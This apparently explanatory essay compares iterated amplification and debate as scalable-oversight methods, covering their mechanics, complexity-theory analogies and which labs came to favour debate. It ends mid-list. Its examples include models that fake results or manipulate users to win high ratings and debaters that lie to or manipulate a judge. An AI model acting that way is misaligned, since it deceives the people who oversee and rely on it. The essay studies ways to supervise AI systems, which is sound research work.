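# Why alignment researchers came to prefer debate over iterated amplification

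## What are iterated amplification and debate?

Iterated amplification and debate are two methods for training AI systems to answer questions that people cannot check unaided. Both belong to scalable oversight, the branch of AI alignment research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks like these. In iterated amplification, a person answers a question with the help of several copies of a model, and the model then learns to give the same answer on its own. In debate, two models argue before a judge, who picks a winner. A small group at OpenAI published both proposals in 2018, and Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both papers.

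### The missing training signal

Training a model requires a signal of how well it is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal comes from. For some tasks a program can provide it, as when it scores a game of Go, and for others a person can, by labeling an image or judging whether a car is driving well. Neither source is available for a third group of tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do these tasks or take in enough of the situation to tell whether a model has done them well. Waiting for the outcome works in principle, but learning from the long-term health of transit systems would mean waiting ten years for each new batch of data.

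In practice, developers fall back on a proxy, something they can measure that usually goes along with what they want, such as users' reported satisfaction. A model that optimizes hard for reported satisfaction may learn to fake good results or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the difficulty of supervising a model as a series of levels. At the lowest level, people can show the model what to do. At the next, they cannot do the task but can recognize a good result, as most people can with a backflip. At higher levels, an answer may look right but contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second model could point out the flaw, but its objection might be wrong in an equally subtle way, and then somebody has to point that out too. Iterated amplification and debate both use models to help the person at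 these higher levels.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues write H for the person, X for the model, and Amplify^H(X) for the person working with several copies of the model. Training repeats one cycle:

1. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H reads the answer and writes another subquestion, up to a fixed number.
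3. H combines the subanswers into an answer A to the original question.
4. X trains on the pair (Q, A), so that it learns to produce A from Q alone.
5. The cycle starts again with the improved X.

The splitting in the first two steps is called decomposition. The fourth step, in which one fast model learns to reproduce the output of a slow team, is called distillation. To save human time, a second model, H′, learns from the recorded sessions to write subquestions and combine answers as the person would. H′ then generates the training pairs for X.

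At first X answers at random, so it can't help, but the person can still answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. The person can then break slightly harder questions into easy pieces for X to answer, X learns the results, and the process repeats. The team must always do somewhat better than a single copy of X, or X has nothing further to learn. The improvement can be small, since X can still learn from ten copies that together do 10 per cent better than one.

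One of the paper's toy experiments makes the mechanism easy to see. The model received a permutation σ of 64 elements, that is, a rule that sends each element to another, and had to say where an element x ends up after many applications of the rule. A hand-written algorithm took the person's place and used the identity

σ^{2k}(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)).

To find where x lands after 2k applications of the rule, one copy of the model works out where x lands after k applications, and another works out where that element lands after k more. A model that can handle two and three applications can therefore help with four to seven, and the range roughly doubles each time. The decomposing algorithm had to answer about 7,000 queries, whereas supervised learning on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples for tasks of this kind. Christiano and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't test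 whether people can split up interesting real questions, since the split here was known in advance.

The model trains only on questions and final answers, not on the decomposition, so it may reach those answers by a quite different method from the team's.

The fourth step can vary. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the version above, in which the model copies the team's answers, imitative amplification. Alternatively, the person can use the subanswers to score an answer the model has already given, and the model then trains to raise its score. Irving's lecture slides, *Safety at OpenAI* (2019), present the method this way. DeepMind researchers proposed a similar method, recursive reward modeling, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In that method, agents that people have already trained on simpler tasks help them evaluate the next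 agent's work.

### HCH, the ideal behind amplification

If distillation were perfect, X would answer like the person after the first cycle. After the second, it would answer like the person if they could consult copies of themselves, and after the third, those copies could consult copies of their own. If everyone in this hierarchy asked three subquestions, the tenth level below the top would contain 3^10, or 59,049, people.

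Christiano calls the limit HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) defines it using a man called Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine. Christiano called this the best precise account he knew of a person's "enlightened judgment", but said it had plenty of problems. One, raised by a commenter under the post, is that the definition refers to itself, so more than one machine may satisfy it, and some of those machines could behave strangely.

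The case for amplification rests on two claims. One is that HCH, a large tree of people who each do a small task, would give good answers. The other is that the trained model comes close to HCH, which it cannot always do. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* gives the example of chess. An infinitely deep HCH could play perfectly by searching every line to the end, but no model can compress that search into a quick reply.

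### Debate

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same.

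The debaters train by self-play, as AlphaZero did to learn Go and chess. One model plays both sides, and the sign of its reward flips with each turn. As it gets better at finding flaws, it also needs to give answers with fewer flaws. People cannot judge every debate. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, explained in an interview with Daniel Filan that a second model learns to imitate human verdicts and acts as the judge in training, with new human judgments added as the debates change. After training, a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

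Irving and colleagues rest the case that winning a debate tracks truth on one claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, a dishonest answer loses to a competent opponent, so the best opening move is an answer that survives attack. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some kinds of question and not others.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) formalizes debate for yes-or-no questions. Let V be a judge that outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first debater argues for yes and has an expected payoff of P[V = 1], the probability that the judge says yes. The second argues for no and has an expected payoff of 1 − P[V = 1]. In a sound protocol, the debater on the correct side has a strategy that earns the larger expected payoff, whatever the opponent does. Self-play then pushes the model towards correct answers.

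All of this is about debaters who play well. Barnes told Filan that a single transcript proves little, because the winning answer has been tested only against the criticisms the loser thought to raise.

### Where to go on holiday

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question "Where should I go on vacation?", and Barnes carries the same question through amplification.

Under amplification, the person begins by breaking the question of where to go on vacation into subquestions, such as which climates they like, what flights cost, and whether they need a passport and have one ready. A separate copy of the model looks into each. The passport question may split again, into how long a new passport takes and whether a faster service exists. The person reads the answers, weighs sunshine against cost, and chooses a destination. The model then trains on the original question and that destination,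 and next time it has to answer without the intermediate steps. The person may also start by asking how to make the decision. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a podcast interview, Irving said that Christiano was inclined to make the first subquestion something like "What would be a good way to decide where to go on vacation?"

In debate, each debater starts by naming a destination. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. A judge who stopped here would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time, so the judge now prefers Alaska. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing further that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins.

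The debaters leave out much of what a travel agent would mention, such as how the beaches compare or that Alaska is pleasant in summer. They also may not change position. If Alice had answered the Bali proposal with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she should lose, because she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best choice. These rules would make a conversation between friends irritating. They make sense only if we assume that each debater has already picked the strongest argument available, so any point left out was not worth making.

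Under amplification, the passport is one of several things the person thought to look into, while in the debate Alice brings it up because she needs an objection to Bali.

Irving described the relation between amplification and debate in terms of a tree of questions. If a question breaks down into three subquestions and the model answers all three, the person in amplification relies on all three answers. In debate, the opponent picks the answer most likely to be false, and the argument continues only down that branch. The transcript is a single path from the top of the tree to a fact the judge can check. If strong opponents keep choosing the path and never reach a false answer, the judge has reason to trust the whole tree, including the branches that were never examined.

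### How the parts correspond

This likeness goes back to debate's origin, as Irving and colleagues write that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification". Their paper came out in May 2018, five months before the amplification paper, but amplification was the older idea. Christiano had first posted his definition of HCH in January 2016.

Irving told the Future of Life Institute how he moved from amplification to debate. He worried that repeatedly splitting tasks and recombining the results would make amplification too slow to compete with less safe ways of building AI. He had also been thinking about a model that explains its answers, which seemed to need another model to explain the explanations, and so on without end. Then DeepMind's AlphaGo became very strong at Go with the help of explicitly searching possible moves. Irving realized that if each explaining model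 looked for flaws in the previous model's output, the endless series would become a two-player zero-sum game, which machine learning was evidently good at.

In their paper, Irving and colleagues set the parts of the two systems side by side. They divide amplification into an Answerer, which answers questions, a Questioner, which proposes subquestions, and a Checker, which turns the subanswers into a final answer. (In the amplification paper, H′ does the last two jobs.)

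| Amplification | How it learns | Debate | How it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerer | Copies the answers the team arrives at | First debater | Reward for beating the second debater |
| Questioner | Copies subquestions that people write | Second debater | Reward for beating the first debater |
| Checker | Copies the way people combine subanswers | Judge | A person, or a model that predicts human verdicts |

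The Answerer corresponds to a debater and the Checker to the judge, but the Questioner has no close counterpart in debate. The Questioner learns to ask what a person would ask, and it isn't rewarded for catching the Answerer in a mistake. The second debater learns to make whatever arguments win, including objections that no person would have come up with.

Debate also differs from amplification in giving one verdict on a whole game rather than feedback at each step. Christiano and colleagues think the largest conceptual difference is who answers the subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of the model with no stake in the main question answers each one, whereas in debate the answer comes from a debater whose reward depends on defending a position.

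Designers can make debate more like amplification by starting debaters off on statements written by people, or make amplification more like debate by training the Questioner as an opponent, which adds the self-play that amplification otherwise lacks. Anyone who prefers debate is therefore choosing between the standard versions, and the choice is mostly about the Questioner.

### Why both reach PSPACE

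Irving and colleagues also compare the methods using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this algorithm can answer the questions in the class P. If a model proposes a solution and the algorithm only checks it, the two together can answer questions in NP, many of which seem far harder to solve than to check.

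A second model that replies with an objection y takes them further, to questions of the form

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

In words, there is an answer x to the question q such that, for every objection y the opponent raises, the judge H still accepts x. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

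Amplification reaches the same class as debate by recursively splitting questions into subquestions, to a polynomial depth. Both reach it because the tree of subquestions, or of possible debates, is only polynomially deep, though it may be exponentially large. A program can therefore work through the tree one branch at a time, storing only the current branch.

One example task is counting the primes below 2^100. Under amplification, a person asks one copy of the model for the count in the lower half of the range and another for the count in the upper half, then adds the two. The copies do the same with their halves, and after 100 halvings each range holds a single number. In a debate, Alice states the total and the count for each half. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half, Bob chooses again, and after 100 choices they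 disagree about one number, which the judge tests for primality. Both methods produce a correct total, although the amplification tree has about 10^30 leaves and the judge in the debate checks only one of them.

Debate uses a second model even though a theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any PSPACE result. The reason, given in Irving's slides, is that the theorem's proof first turns the problem into algebra over finite fields, and a model that plays well on reasonable Go boards would play poorly on boards converted this way. Amplification and debate work on the original question, without this conversion.

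Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only", and the results rest on strong assumptions. The models have unlimited computing power. Training finds perfect play in debate, and in amplification the model learns an exponentially large tree without error. Most importantly, the algorithm that stands in for the human never misreads a statement or favours a conclusion because it already believed it. Since both methods reach the same complexity class under these assumptions, the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. It does suggest that a limited judge can supervise a much stronger model if the judge is good enough. Irving expected a threshold in reasoning ability and morality, below which either method makes no progress or ends in disaster. He felt that humans were near that threshold, though he described the threshold itself as mostly an educated guess.

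## Which organisations came to prefer debate, and when?

Google DeepMind stated its preference for debate most clearly in writing. In 2025 it planned to make debate the main focus of its work on amplified oversight, its name for scalable oversight. But it compared debate with weak-to-strong generalization, a newer approach, and not with amplification. At OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems and studies their risks), the preference shows mostly in what people chose to work on.

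### OpenAI's few years of debate

In 2018 the inventors did not claim that either method was better. In a LessWrong discussion of the debate paper that year, Irving said it was too early to distinguish the two in practice. He suggested that debate might need shorter arguments, because a person may not think of the subquestion that exposes a flaw. Amplification looked less adversarial, since the model only copies answers, but neither he nor Christiano wanted to put much weight on that. Christiano added an argument for debate that he had been using in 2015. He said that amplification's training may never reach an error deep in the tree of subquestions, whereas a debater has an incentive to raise it in order to win.

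OpenAI then assigned people to work on debate. Irving hired Barnes to run a debate experiment with human participants, and in 2019 he and Amanda Askell called for social scientists to help with such experiments. Readers of the project's public writing would still have thought of amplification first, because Christiano had blogged about it at length. *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography*, a reading list that a forum member compiled in about April 2020, originally had an entry for amplification and none for debate. A reader asked the compiler to add debate, and then remarked that Christiano's team at OpenAI seemed to be working mostly on debate rather than amplification, even though less had been written about debate.

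The remark probably dates from the spring of 2020, because the reader cited a progress report on debate as recent. The remark is only an impression, apparently from someone outside the team, but it fits what the team was doing. In August 2020, Barnes was publicly looking for adversarial collaborators to test the team's debate protocol.

This concentration on debate did not last long. Irving went to DeepMind in 2019, and Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021. Barnes was still at OpenAI in April 2021, when she discussed debate on Filan's podcast, AXRP (2021), but by then she and Christiano had both written about a third idea, imitative generalization. It is meant to train a model to draw conclusions from data as a person would, without anyone having to label each item.

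Jan Leike, first author of DeepMind's 2018 paper on recursive reward modeling, joined OpenAI in 2021 to lead its alignment work. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an outside survey from 2022, lists recursive reward modeling as part of OpenAI's approach, along with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the model trains to produce outputs they rate highly. The survey describes automating alignment research as the next step. Its entry on OpenAI does not mention debate.

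Recursive reward modeling is closer to amplification than to debate, because its helpers assist an evaluator and are not rewarded for beating an opponent. The disagreements over OpenAI's plans in 2023 were also partly between methods of this kind. One participant in a forum discussion understood Leike to want systems that carry out experiments, with people evaluating the results as they would an employee's output. The participant preferred to evaluate proposed actions on paper before anyone carried them out, and connected this disagreement to the difference between amplification and recursive reward modeling.

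OpenAI researchers trained models to write critiques, first of summaries in 2022 and then of computer code in 2024. Whether that counts as debate depends on how broadly one uses the word. In 2023 they also tried weak-to-strong generalization, which leaves the supervisor's mistakes uncorrected and looks for ways to train a strong model to generalize well despite them. So OpenAI, which invented both debate and amplification, worked mainly on debate for perhaps two years and then moved to other research. Nothing in this record suggests that it tested the two methods against each other and chose the better one.

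### DeepMind

Irving continued the work at DeepMind, where by 2022 he led the scalable alignment team. In AXRP's July 2022 interview, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan asked what had happened to debate. Irving said he was still working towards it. He had not yet implemented the full system, with long debates over many rounds, and thought most of the major uncertainties about whether it would work remained.

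Irving's team had meanwhile published components that a debate system could use. One was GopherCite, a language model that supports its answers with quotations from sources it has looked up. He thought that the facts everyone already knows were too few to settle debates on interesting questions, and citations add to them. In another project, one language model wrote on the order of a million questions to provoke another into bad answers, and a classifier picked out the likely failures for people to inspect. Neither project involved two debaters arguing before a judge.

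DeepMind described its plans in similar terms when it advertised jobs on the team in the spring of 2022. The plan had three parts:

- give people help in supervising strong agents;
- make sure that an agent's explanations match its actual reasoning;
- search for failures that do not occur in normal use.

DeepMind's advertisement described debate as "an example proposal" for the first part. Debate was not sufficient on its own, because an agent might decide what to do and then invent a justification that sounds good in a debate. DeepMind expected the final system to differ from pure debate in many ways. The advertisement did not compare debate with amplification, so it shows that debate was the team's leading example but not what the team had rejected.

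Debate remained a priority at DeepMind after Irving left for the UK AI Security Institute in 2024, which suggests that it was not only his personal project. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) listed amplified oversight as one of the team's three "big bets" of the previous year and a half. The other two were frontier safety, which includes testing models for dangerous capabilities, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. All the work described under amplified oversight was about debate, including theory, such as the doubly-efficient protocol, and experiments in which language models debated without being trained to do so.

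The experiments had gone worse than the theory predicted. Shah and colleagues thought the debaters' arguments were quite good and the problem was that the models judged them badly. They planned to train better judges first, and then to train the debaters as well.

A reader of the summary objected to this way of working, saying that the field had discussed and refined debate on paper for six years after it was proposed, and that it did not work as expected when researchers finally tried it. Rohin Shah replied that he still basically believed the theoretical case from six years before. He thought the experiments showed what had to change for practice to match the theory, and he disagreed fairly strongly with simply improving whatever already worked. His commitment to debate therefore rested on the theory, and early experimental failures did little to weaken it.

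DeepMind kept the same priorities in its plans for 2025. It said it was concentrating on debate because the method's theoretical properties let researchers study parts of the problem before superhuman systems exist, and because language models now let them test how debate works in practice. DeepMind was more hopeful about improving the supervisor's signal through debate than about understanding and controlling how a model generalizes from a poor signal, as in weak-to-strong generalization.

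DeepMind grouped amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate together as ways to improve human oversight, and said that the first two had much in common with debate. It noted that amplification initially leaves a person with the burden of combining the subanswers, and that recursive reward modeling requires somebody to decide which simpler problems the helper agents should learn. DeepMind mentioned these difficulties in a short description of the methods and did not cite them as reasons for choosing debate.

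Its two stated reasons also don't clearly distinguish debate from amplification. Language models make it possible to experiment with amplification too. On theory, the 2018 analysis put both methods in PSPACE. Researchers had since developed more theory for debate, such as the doubly-efficient protocol and a form of cross-examination that extends the analysis to a larger class of problems. That is a sensible reason to continue with debate, but they had developed this theory partly because they were already working on debate.

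### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

At Anthropic, the plainest statement on debate comes from Samuel Bowman (2023), who described his research with collaborators at New York University and Anthropic in a December talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. They aimed to get reliable answers from language models to factual questions that no person could otherwise answer. He said the main agenda was "human-moderated AI-AI debate", which grew out of the 2018 paper and later work by Irving, Askell, Barnes and others.

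In Bowman's version, a human judge chooses between two answers, and each debater argues for the one it is assigned. The debaters train on the judge's confidence. If the judge is 75 per cent confident in answer A, the debater for A gets a small reward and its opponent a small penalty. Debaters have to support their factual claims with evidence, such as a scientific paper or code that the judge can run. The judge takes part in the conversation and should settle on an answer only after seeing a fully satisfactory case for it. If one debater argues much better than the other but leaves important questions open, the verdict should be 50-50. Bowman was content for many debates to end that way, provided the confident verdicts were right.

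He acknowledged that this gives the judge two partly redundant protections. A judge who accepts only a complete argument should be hard to fool even without an opponent, but he wanted the opponent as well because he did not trust human reasoning to be that robust.

A member of the audience asked why the models should defend positions they might not believe, when scientists get at the truth through peer review, where authors argue for what they think is right and reviewers criticize it. Bowman answered that peer review works because we can assume the authors mean what they say. He did not want to assume that a language model, asked which side is correct, would pick the side its evidence best supports. He compared the situation to a criminal trial, where everybody's motives are somewhat suspect. Although Bowman did not make the comparison, the same worry applies to amplification, which depends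 on copies of the model giving helpful answers to subquestions.

His account shows that debate was the main approach of one research group that included Anthropic staff. It is not a statement of company policy, and he does not rank debate above amplification. Amodei co-wrote both 2018 papers and went on to lead Anthropic, but that does not show which method the company preferred.

The UK AI Security Institute published its position after Irving had joined. In May 2025, its alignment team released *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which calls debate a promising method for solving part of the alignment problem. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The team committed substantial effort to debate by basing its sketch on it, but the claim that debate is "promising" for "part" of the problem is cautious and does not mention amplification.

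| Date | Organisation | Position on debate | Evidence | Alternative named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI | Too early to distinguish from amplification in practice | Forum comment by Irving | Amplification |
| About 2020 | OpenAI | Most of Christiano's team seems to work on it | A forum reader's impression | Amplification |
| 2022 | OpenAI | Missing from a summary of its approach | Outside survey | Recursive reward modeling and RLHF |
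| 2022 | DeepMind | An example of how agents could critique themselves | Job advertisement | None |
| December 2023 | Anthropic and New York University | Main agenda of one research group | Researcher's talk | None |
| October 2024 | Google DeepMind | Subject of all the listed work on amplified oversight | Team's summary of its work | None |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | Main focus of planned work on amplified oversight | Stated plan | Weak-to-strong generalization |
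| May 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Promising for part of the alignment problem | Safety case sketch | None |

The latest entries date from the first half of 2025. Research teams can change direction in much less time than has passed since then, so the entries do not show what any of the four organisations preferred in late 2026.

The organisations were also less independent of one another than they appear in the table. Irving worked on debate at OpenAI, led the team that pursued it at DeepMind, and then joined the UK institute. Bowman's group openly built on his paper. The best evidence that the preference did not depend on Irving is that Google DeepMind continued to prefer debate after he left.

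Few people were involved in any of these choices. The 2022 survey counted about 30 alignment researchers at OpenAI across all methods. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) put safety teams at less than 5 per cent of staff in each of five large AI companies. With groups this small, one researcher's move can change what a company appears to prefer.

### How much is a change of label?

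The word "debate" also came to cover more than the contest proposed in 2018. In 2022 Irving told AXRP that debate in the most general sense was "just the idea of having models that are critiquing themselves". He was pretty confident that future systems would do this, but less confident about the rest. The job advertisement from the same year presents "agents should critique themselves" as the correct interpretation of the debate idea.

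This definition is broad enough to include much work that nobody would have called debate in 2018. It covers OpenAI's critique models and Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022 in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a written list of rules. Constitutional AI has no opponent trying to win and no person judging the individual exchanges. Even amplification would qualify whenever the person asks a copy of the model what is wrong with a draft answer. If "debate" means self-critique, almost everybody came to prefer it, but they did not reject amplification by doing so.

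Irving had also changed his mind about the judge. He now thought it was obviously wrong to keep the judge silent until the verdict, because people need to ask clarifying questions and say what they currently believe in case they have misunderstood something. He expected much of this to follow from the game's incentives. If Alice thinks she is winning but isn't sure, she has reason to check with the judge before the end, so that she can clear up any misconception.

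Filan raised the concern that debaters would want to consult the judge constantly, which takes up human time, and that what they learned might help them manipulate the judge. Irving thought the benefits strongly outweighed the drawbacks. He would not feel safe with a strong malicious debater limited only by a poor understanding of people, and wanted a game in which honest play wins even when the debaters understand the judge well.

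Bowman's judge also took part in the conversation. Both versions make debate more like amplification, because the person again does some of the Questioner's job, which the first debate proposal had given to an opponent.

Amplification had been moving toward debate since 2018. In the forum exchange with Irving, Christiano said he imagined training it in the long run with a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. He called the reinforcement learning version, in which a person uses subanswers to choose between two answers, very similar to debate. He pointed out that it hardly matters whether the person or the models choose the topics, because the person can always ask which subquestion to pose next.

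Debate and amplification still differ on a point that Christiano and colleagues stressed in 2018, which is whether the model answering a subquestion has a stake in the main question. Suppose the main question is whether a new bridge design is safe, and the person asks how much load one of its joints can bear. Under amplification, the model tries to give the answer that a person would judge best if that had been the main question. In a debate, a model that has already called the bridge safe gives whatever answer about the joint will help it win, and a second model has a reason to attack that answer. Work on critiques is compatible with either arrangement, so a project that trains a model to find flaws does not by itself show which one its researchers prefer.

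Some projects kept the name "debate" but gave up part of the original ambition. Bowman said his version would get stuck if even the simplest argument for the correct answer was too complex for a human judge. He knew the original proposal aimed at such cases, but thought it had open theoretical problems to solve first. His group therefore kept the 2018 paper's opposing debaters, but not the ability to handle such cases, which had made debate and amplification look equivalent in theory.

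The change of label explains much of the apparent shift, but not all of it. DeepMind's theorists were working on debate in the strict sense, between opponents. Bowman's group was training models to win debates, though in a simplified form where each side wrote one long argument and a version of Anthropic's Claude 2 model replaced the human judge. Both groups chose to use an opponent where amplification uses a cooperative questioner.

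## Does an opponent find errors that a cooperative questioner misses?

An opponent can find errors that a cooperative questioner misses, if it can tell which parts to check. This is the oldest argument for preferring debate, and Christiano was already making it in 2015. The argument is weaker against amplification than it seems, because developers can also train amplification's Questioner to act as an opponent.

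### The buried error

In the 2018 forum discussion with Irving, Christiano said debate's main advantage is that it provides a way to choose which subquestions to train on. An amplification tree can contain far more subquestions than training will ever cover.

Suppose a person splits a question into ten subquestions, each of those into ten more, and each of those into ten again. The bottom of the tree then has 1,000 questions, or leaves, each simple enough for the person to check. The model answers 999 of them correctly, but the answer at the top holds only if all 1,000 are correct. The one false leaf makes every answer that depends on it false, including the one at the top. These false answers all agree with one another, so somebody who read only the upper levels would notice nothing wrong.

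If training checks 20 of the 1,000 leaves at random, it has a 2 per cent chance of finding the false one, and it would have to check 500 for an even chance. In a debate, the opponent names the false answer among the first ten, then the false one among the ten below it, and then the false leaf. That takes three moves, and the judge checks one fact. The gap widens quickly as the tree gets deeper, since a tree with ten levels has ten billion leaves but the opponent needs only ten moves.

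### What the opponent has to know

The opponent can reliably reach the false leaf in three moves only if it knows which leaf is false. If it knows only that there is an error somewhere, it has to guess at each level and reaches the false leaf once in 1,000 debates, which is no better than checking a single leaf at random.

Irving and colleagues suggested one way to give the opponent this knowledge. Both debaters can be copies of one model, so each could read the other's activations (the internal values a neural network computes) from earlier turns. Bob could then see when Alice makes a claim she knows is false. The researchers thought this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

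Shared activations help less with the false leaf in the example. Under amplification, the copy that answers a subquestion has no stake in the main question, so a false leaf is more likely to be an honest mistake, and the copy's activations may contain no sign of it. The opponent then has to find the mistake itself, and it may well succeed because it has a reason to look for it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of one model that writes a large change to a program and a second that reviews the code for flaws. Reviewers do find bugs that programmers didn't know about, but they can also be sure that a program has a bug and be unable to find it. A dishonest debater can exploit the same difficulty.

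Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, show how much the knowledge is worth. They point out that the 2018 theorem needs the second debater to work out which of the first debater's subclaims are false, which may be much harder than producing the subclaims. In their own protocol, Bob doesn't have to know. He only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, and he picks one at random, with higher probabilities for those that matter more. His chance of ending at a false leaf is at least

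1/ρ^d,

where d is the number of levels and ρ measures how easily a few errors can overturn the conclusion. If the conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true, one error is enough and ρ is 10. With three levels, Bob's guaranteed chance is 1 in 1,000, the same as for blind guessing.

Bob is much more likely to catch a false argument when a few errors wouldn't change its conclusion. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support her conclusion, and lists 66 that she says do. If at most half of the 99 really do, about a quarter of her list is wrong, so Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of catching her by checking one listed paper at random. With three levels of such arguments, his chance is about 1 in 64, even though the tree has almost a million leaves. If Alice had listed only 50 papers, a single false entry would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50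 to be sure. The protocol therefore lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if it can learn how a human judge decides only by asking the judge questions. In their proof, they treat Bob and the judge as a single honest checker, so in this setting a cooperative checker who samples with Bob's probabilities would find as many errors as a hostile one. In the thousand-leaf example, an opponent has an advantage because it knows where the error is. The reward for winning matters because it gives the opponent a reason to find the error and use that knowledge.

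### Subquestions that nobody asks

In the thousand-leaf example, someone had written down the question that would expose the error. Irving worries instead about subquestions that no person would think to ask. These never enter the tree, so the conclusion can be false even if every subanswer is true.

Amplification can also struggle when a question has many possible subquestions. Suppose there are 1,024 places to go on holiday and the person can compare any two. In a debate, Alice names one, Bob names a better one if there is one, and the person makes a single comparison. An amplification tree has to find the best place in each half of the list, then in each half of those halves, and so on, which takes ten levels and 1,023 comparisons. As the list grows, the debate stays the same length, while the tree's depth grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Bob again has to know the answer,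 since he can only name a better place if he has found one.

According to Irving and colleagues, debate works only if telling a lie is harder than rebutting it in front of a person, while standard amplification requires that lying be harder than exposing the lie through questions. In amplification, a person also has to come up with those questions as well as judge the answers.

Suppose a model calls a new drug safe based on a trial that left out the patients who fell ill and dropped out. Most people would see the problem once it was pointed out. In debate, the opponent can point it out, but in amplification the person has to think to ask whether anyone left the trial. An experienced reviewer would ask, but the more unusual the trick, the less likely anyone is to ask the right question.

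Catching errors is harder for people in amplification than in debate, because it is usually easier to understand a good objection than to come up with one. However, debate also rewards persuasive objections that are wrong.

### Training the Questioner as an opponent

The reply to both arguments appears in the paper that introduced debate. Irving and colleagues proposed to train the Questioner against the Answerer and reward it for subquestions that help the Checker see inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers. The Questioner would no longer have to ask what a person would ask. In the drug example, it could try many lines of questioning and learn that asking about missing patients often exposes false claims of safety. They concluded that the limit set by the human questioner "goes away", and so does debate's advantage in handling many possible subquestions.

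Whether the Questioner learns to find the buried error depends partly on how it is rewarded. In the thousand-leaf tree, the answers agree with one another all the way down to the false leaf. A Questioner rewarded only when the answers in front of it conflict would gain nothing from its first two choices, so it might never learn to make them. It needs a reward that depends on where the whole path ends, as in debate, and Irving and colleagues say that designers can adjust amplification's feedback in this way. The Questioner would then have the same reason as a debater to head for the false leaf, and the same need to know where it is.

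Christiano proposed instead using reinforcement learning for distillation, with the person choosing between two answers. The person can ask the model which subquestion to pose next, so they only have to recognize a good subquestion rather than think of one.

Reinforcement learning at each step helps with subquestions that nobody would have thought of, but it helps less with buried errors. The model still answers each subquestion as if it were the main question. When the person asks where to look next, the model is rewarded if its suggestion seems sensible to a person with some help. Unlike a debater, it earns nothing extra if the suggestion leads to a false leaf two levels later. If Christiano's 2015 argument is right, this training does not fully replace an opponent whose reward depends on the whole debate.

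### Breaking a cryptosystem

Wei Dai, who had commented at length on the debate paper, tested the argument on a case where the useful questions are hard to think of. Suppose the task is to design a strong cryptosystem, a method of encrypting messages, and one subtask is to try to break a proposed design. Dai suggested that if the model learns only by imitating people, its supervisor must be an expert codebreaker who knows how to split codebreaking into smaller steps. Even then, the system would be limited to known attacks unless the supervisor could use amplification to invent new ones. Under debate, or under amplification with reinforcement learning, the supervisor only has to recognize a successful attack, which seems much easier.

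Christiano did not see why the person would have to be an expert. He said that amplification trained by imitation could copy reinforcement learning at roughly the same computing cost. The person splits the task "solve X" into four steps:

1. Ask the model to solve X.
2. Ask it to solve X again.
3. Generate a random candidate solution.
4. Compare the three and keep the best.

The model then trains to give the best of the three as its answer. Most random candidates will be useless, but occasionally one will beat the model's own attempts, and the model will improve. This works even if nobody knows how to break the cipher, as long as somebody can tell when it has been broken.

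Splitting the task this way answers Dai's objection about expertise, but Christiano acknowledged that it is dangerous in the same way as reinforcement learning, because it may introduce a search for high-scoring solutions that is not aligned with the person's aims. The four steps keep whatever scores best, regardless of how the model found it. Christiano wanted a safer way to split the task and didn't see why finding one should take an expert codebreaker, but he did not offer a safer split for this example. He also agreed that some problems have no useful structure and can only be solved by trial and error. In those cases, he said, amplification would have to "sanitize" the attempts by controlling how the model generates them or how the person evaluates them.

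Dai then asked what reinforcement learning was for, if it didn't allow a less expert supervisor. Christiano gave several reasons why imitation alone was unlikely to work:

- It is generally much harder to imitate an expert exactly than to do the task that the expert is doing.
- A model that imitates only approximately may lose what mattered. A robot that roughly copies the movements of picking up a glass may not pick up the glass.
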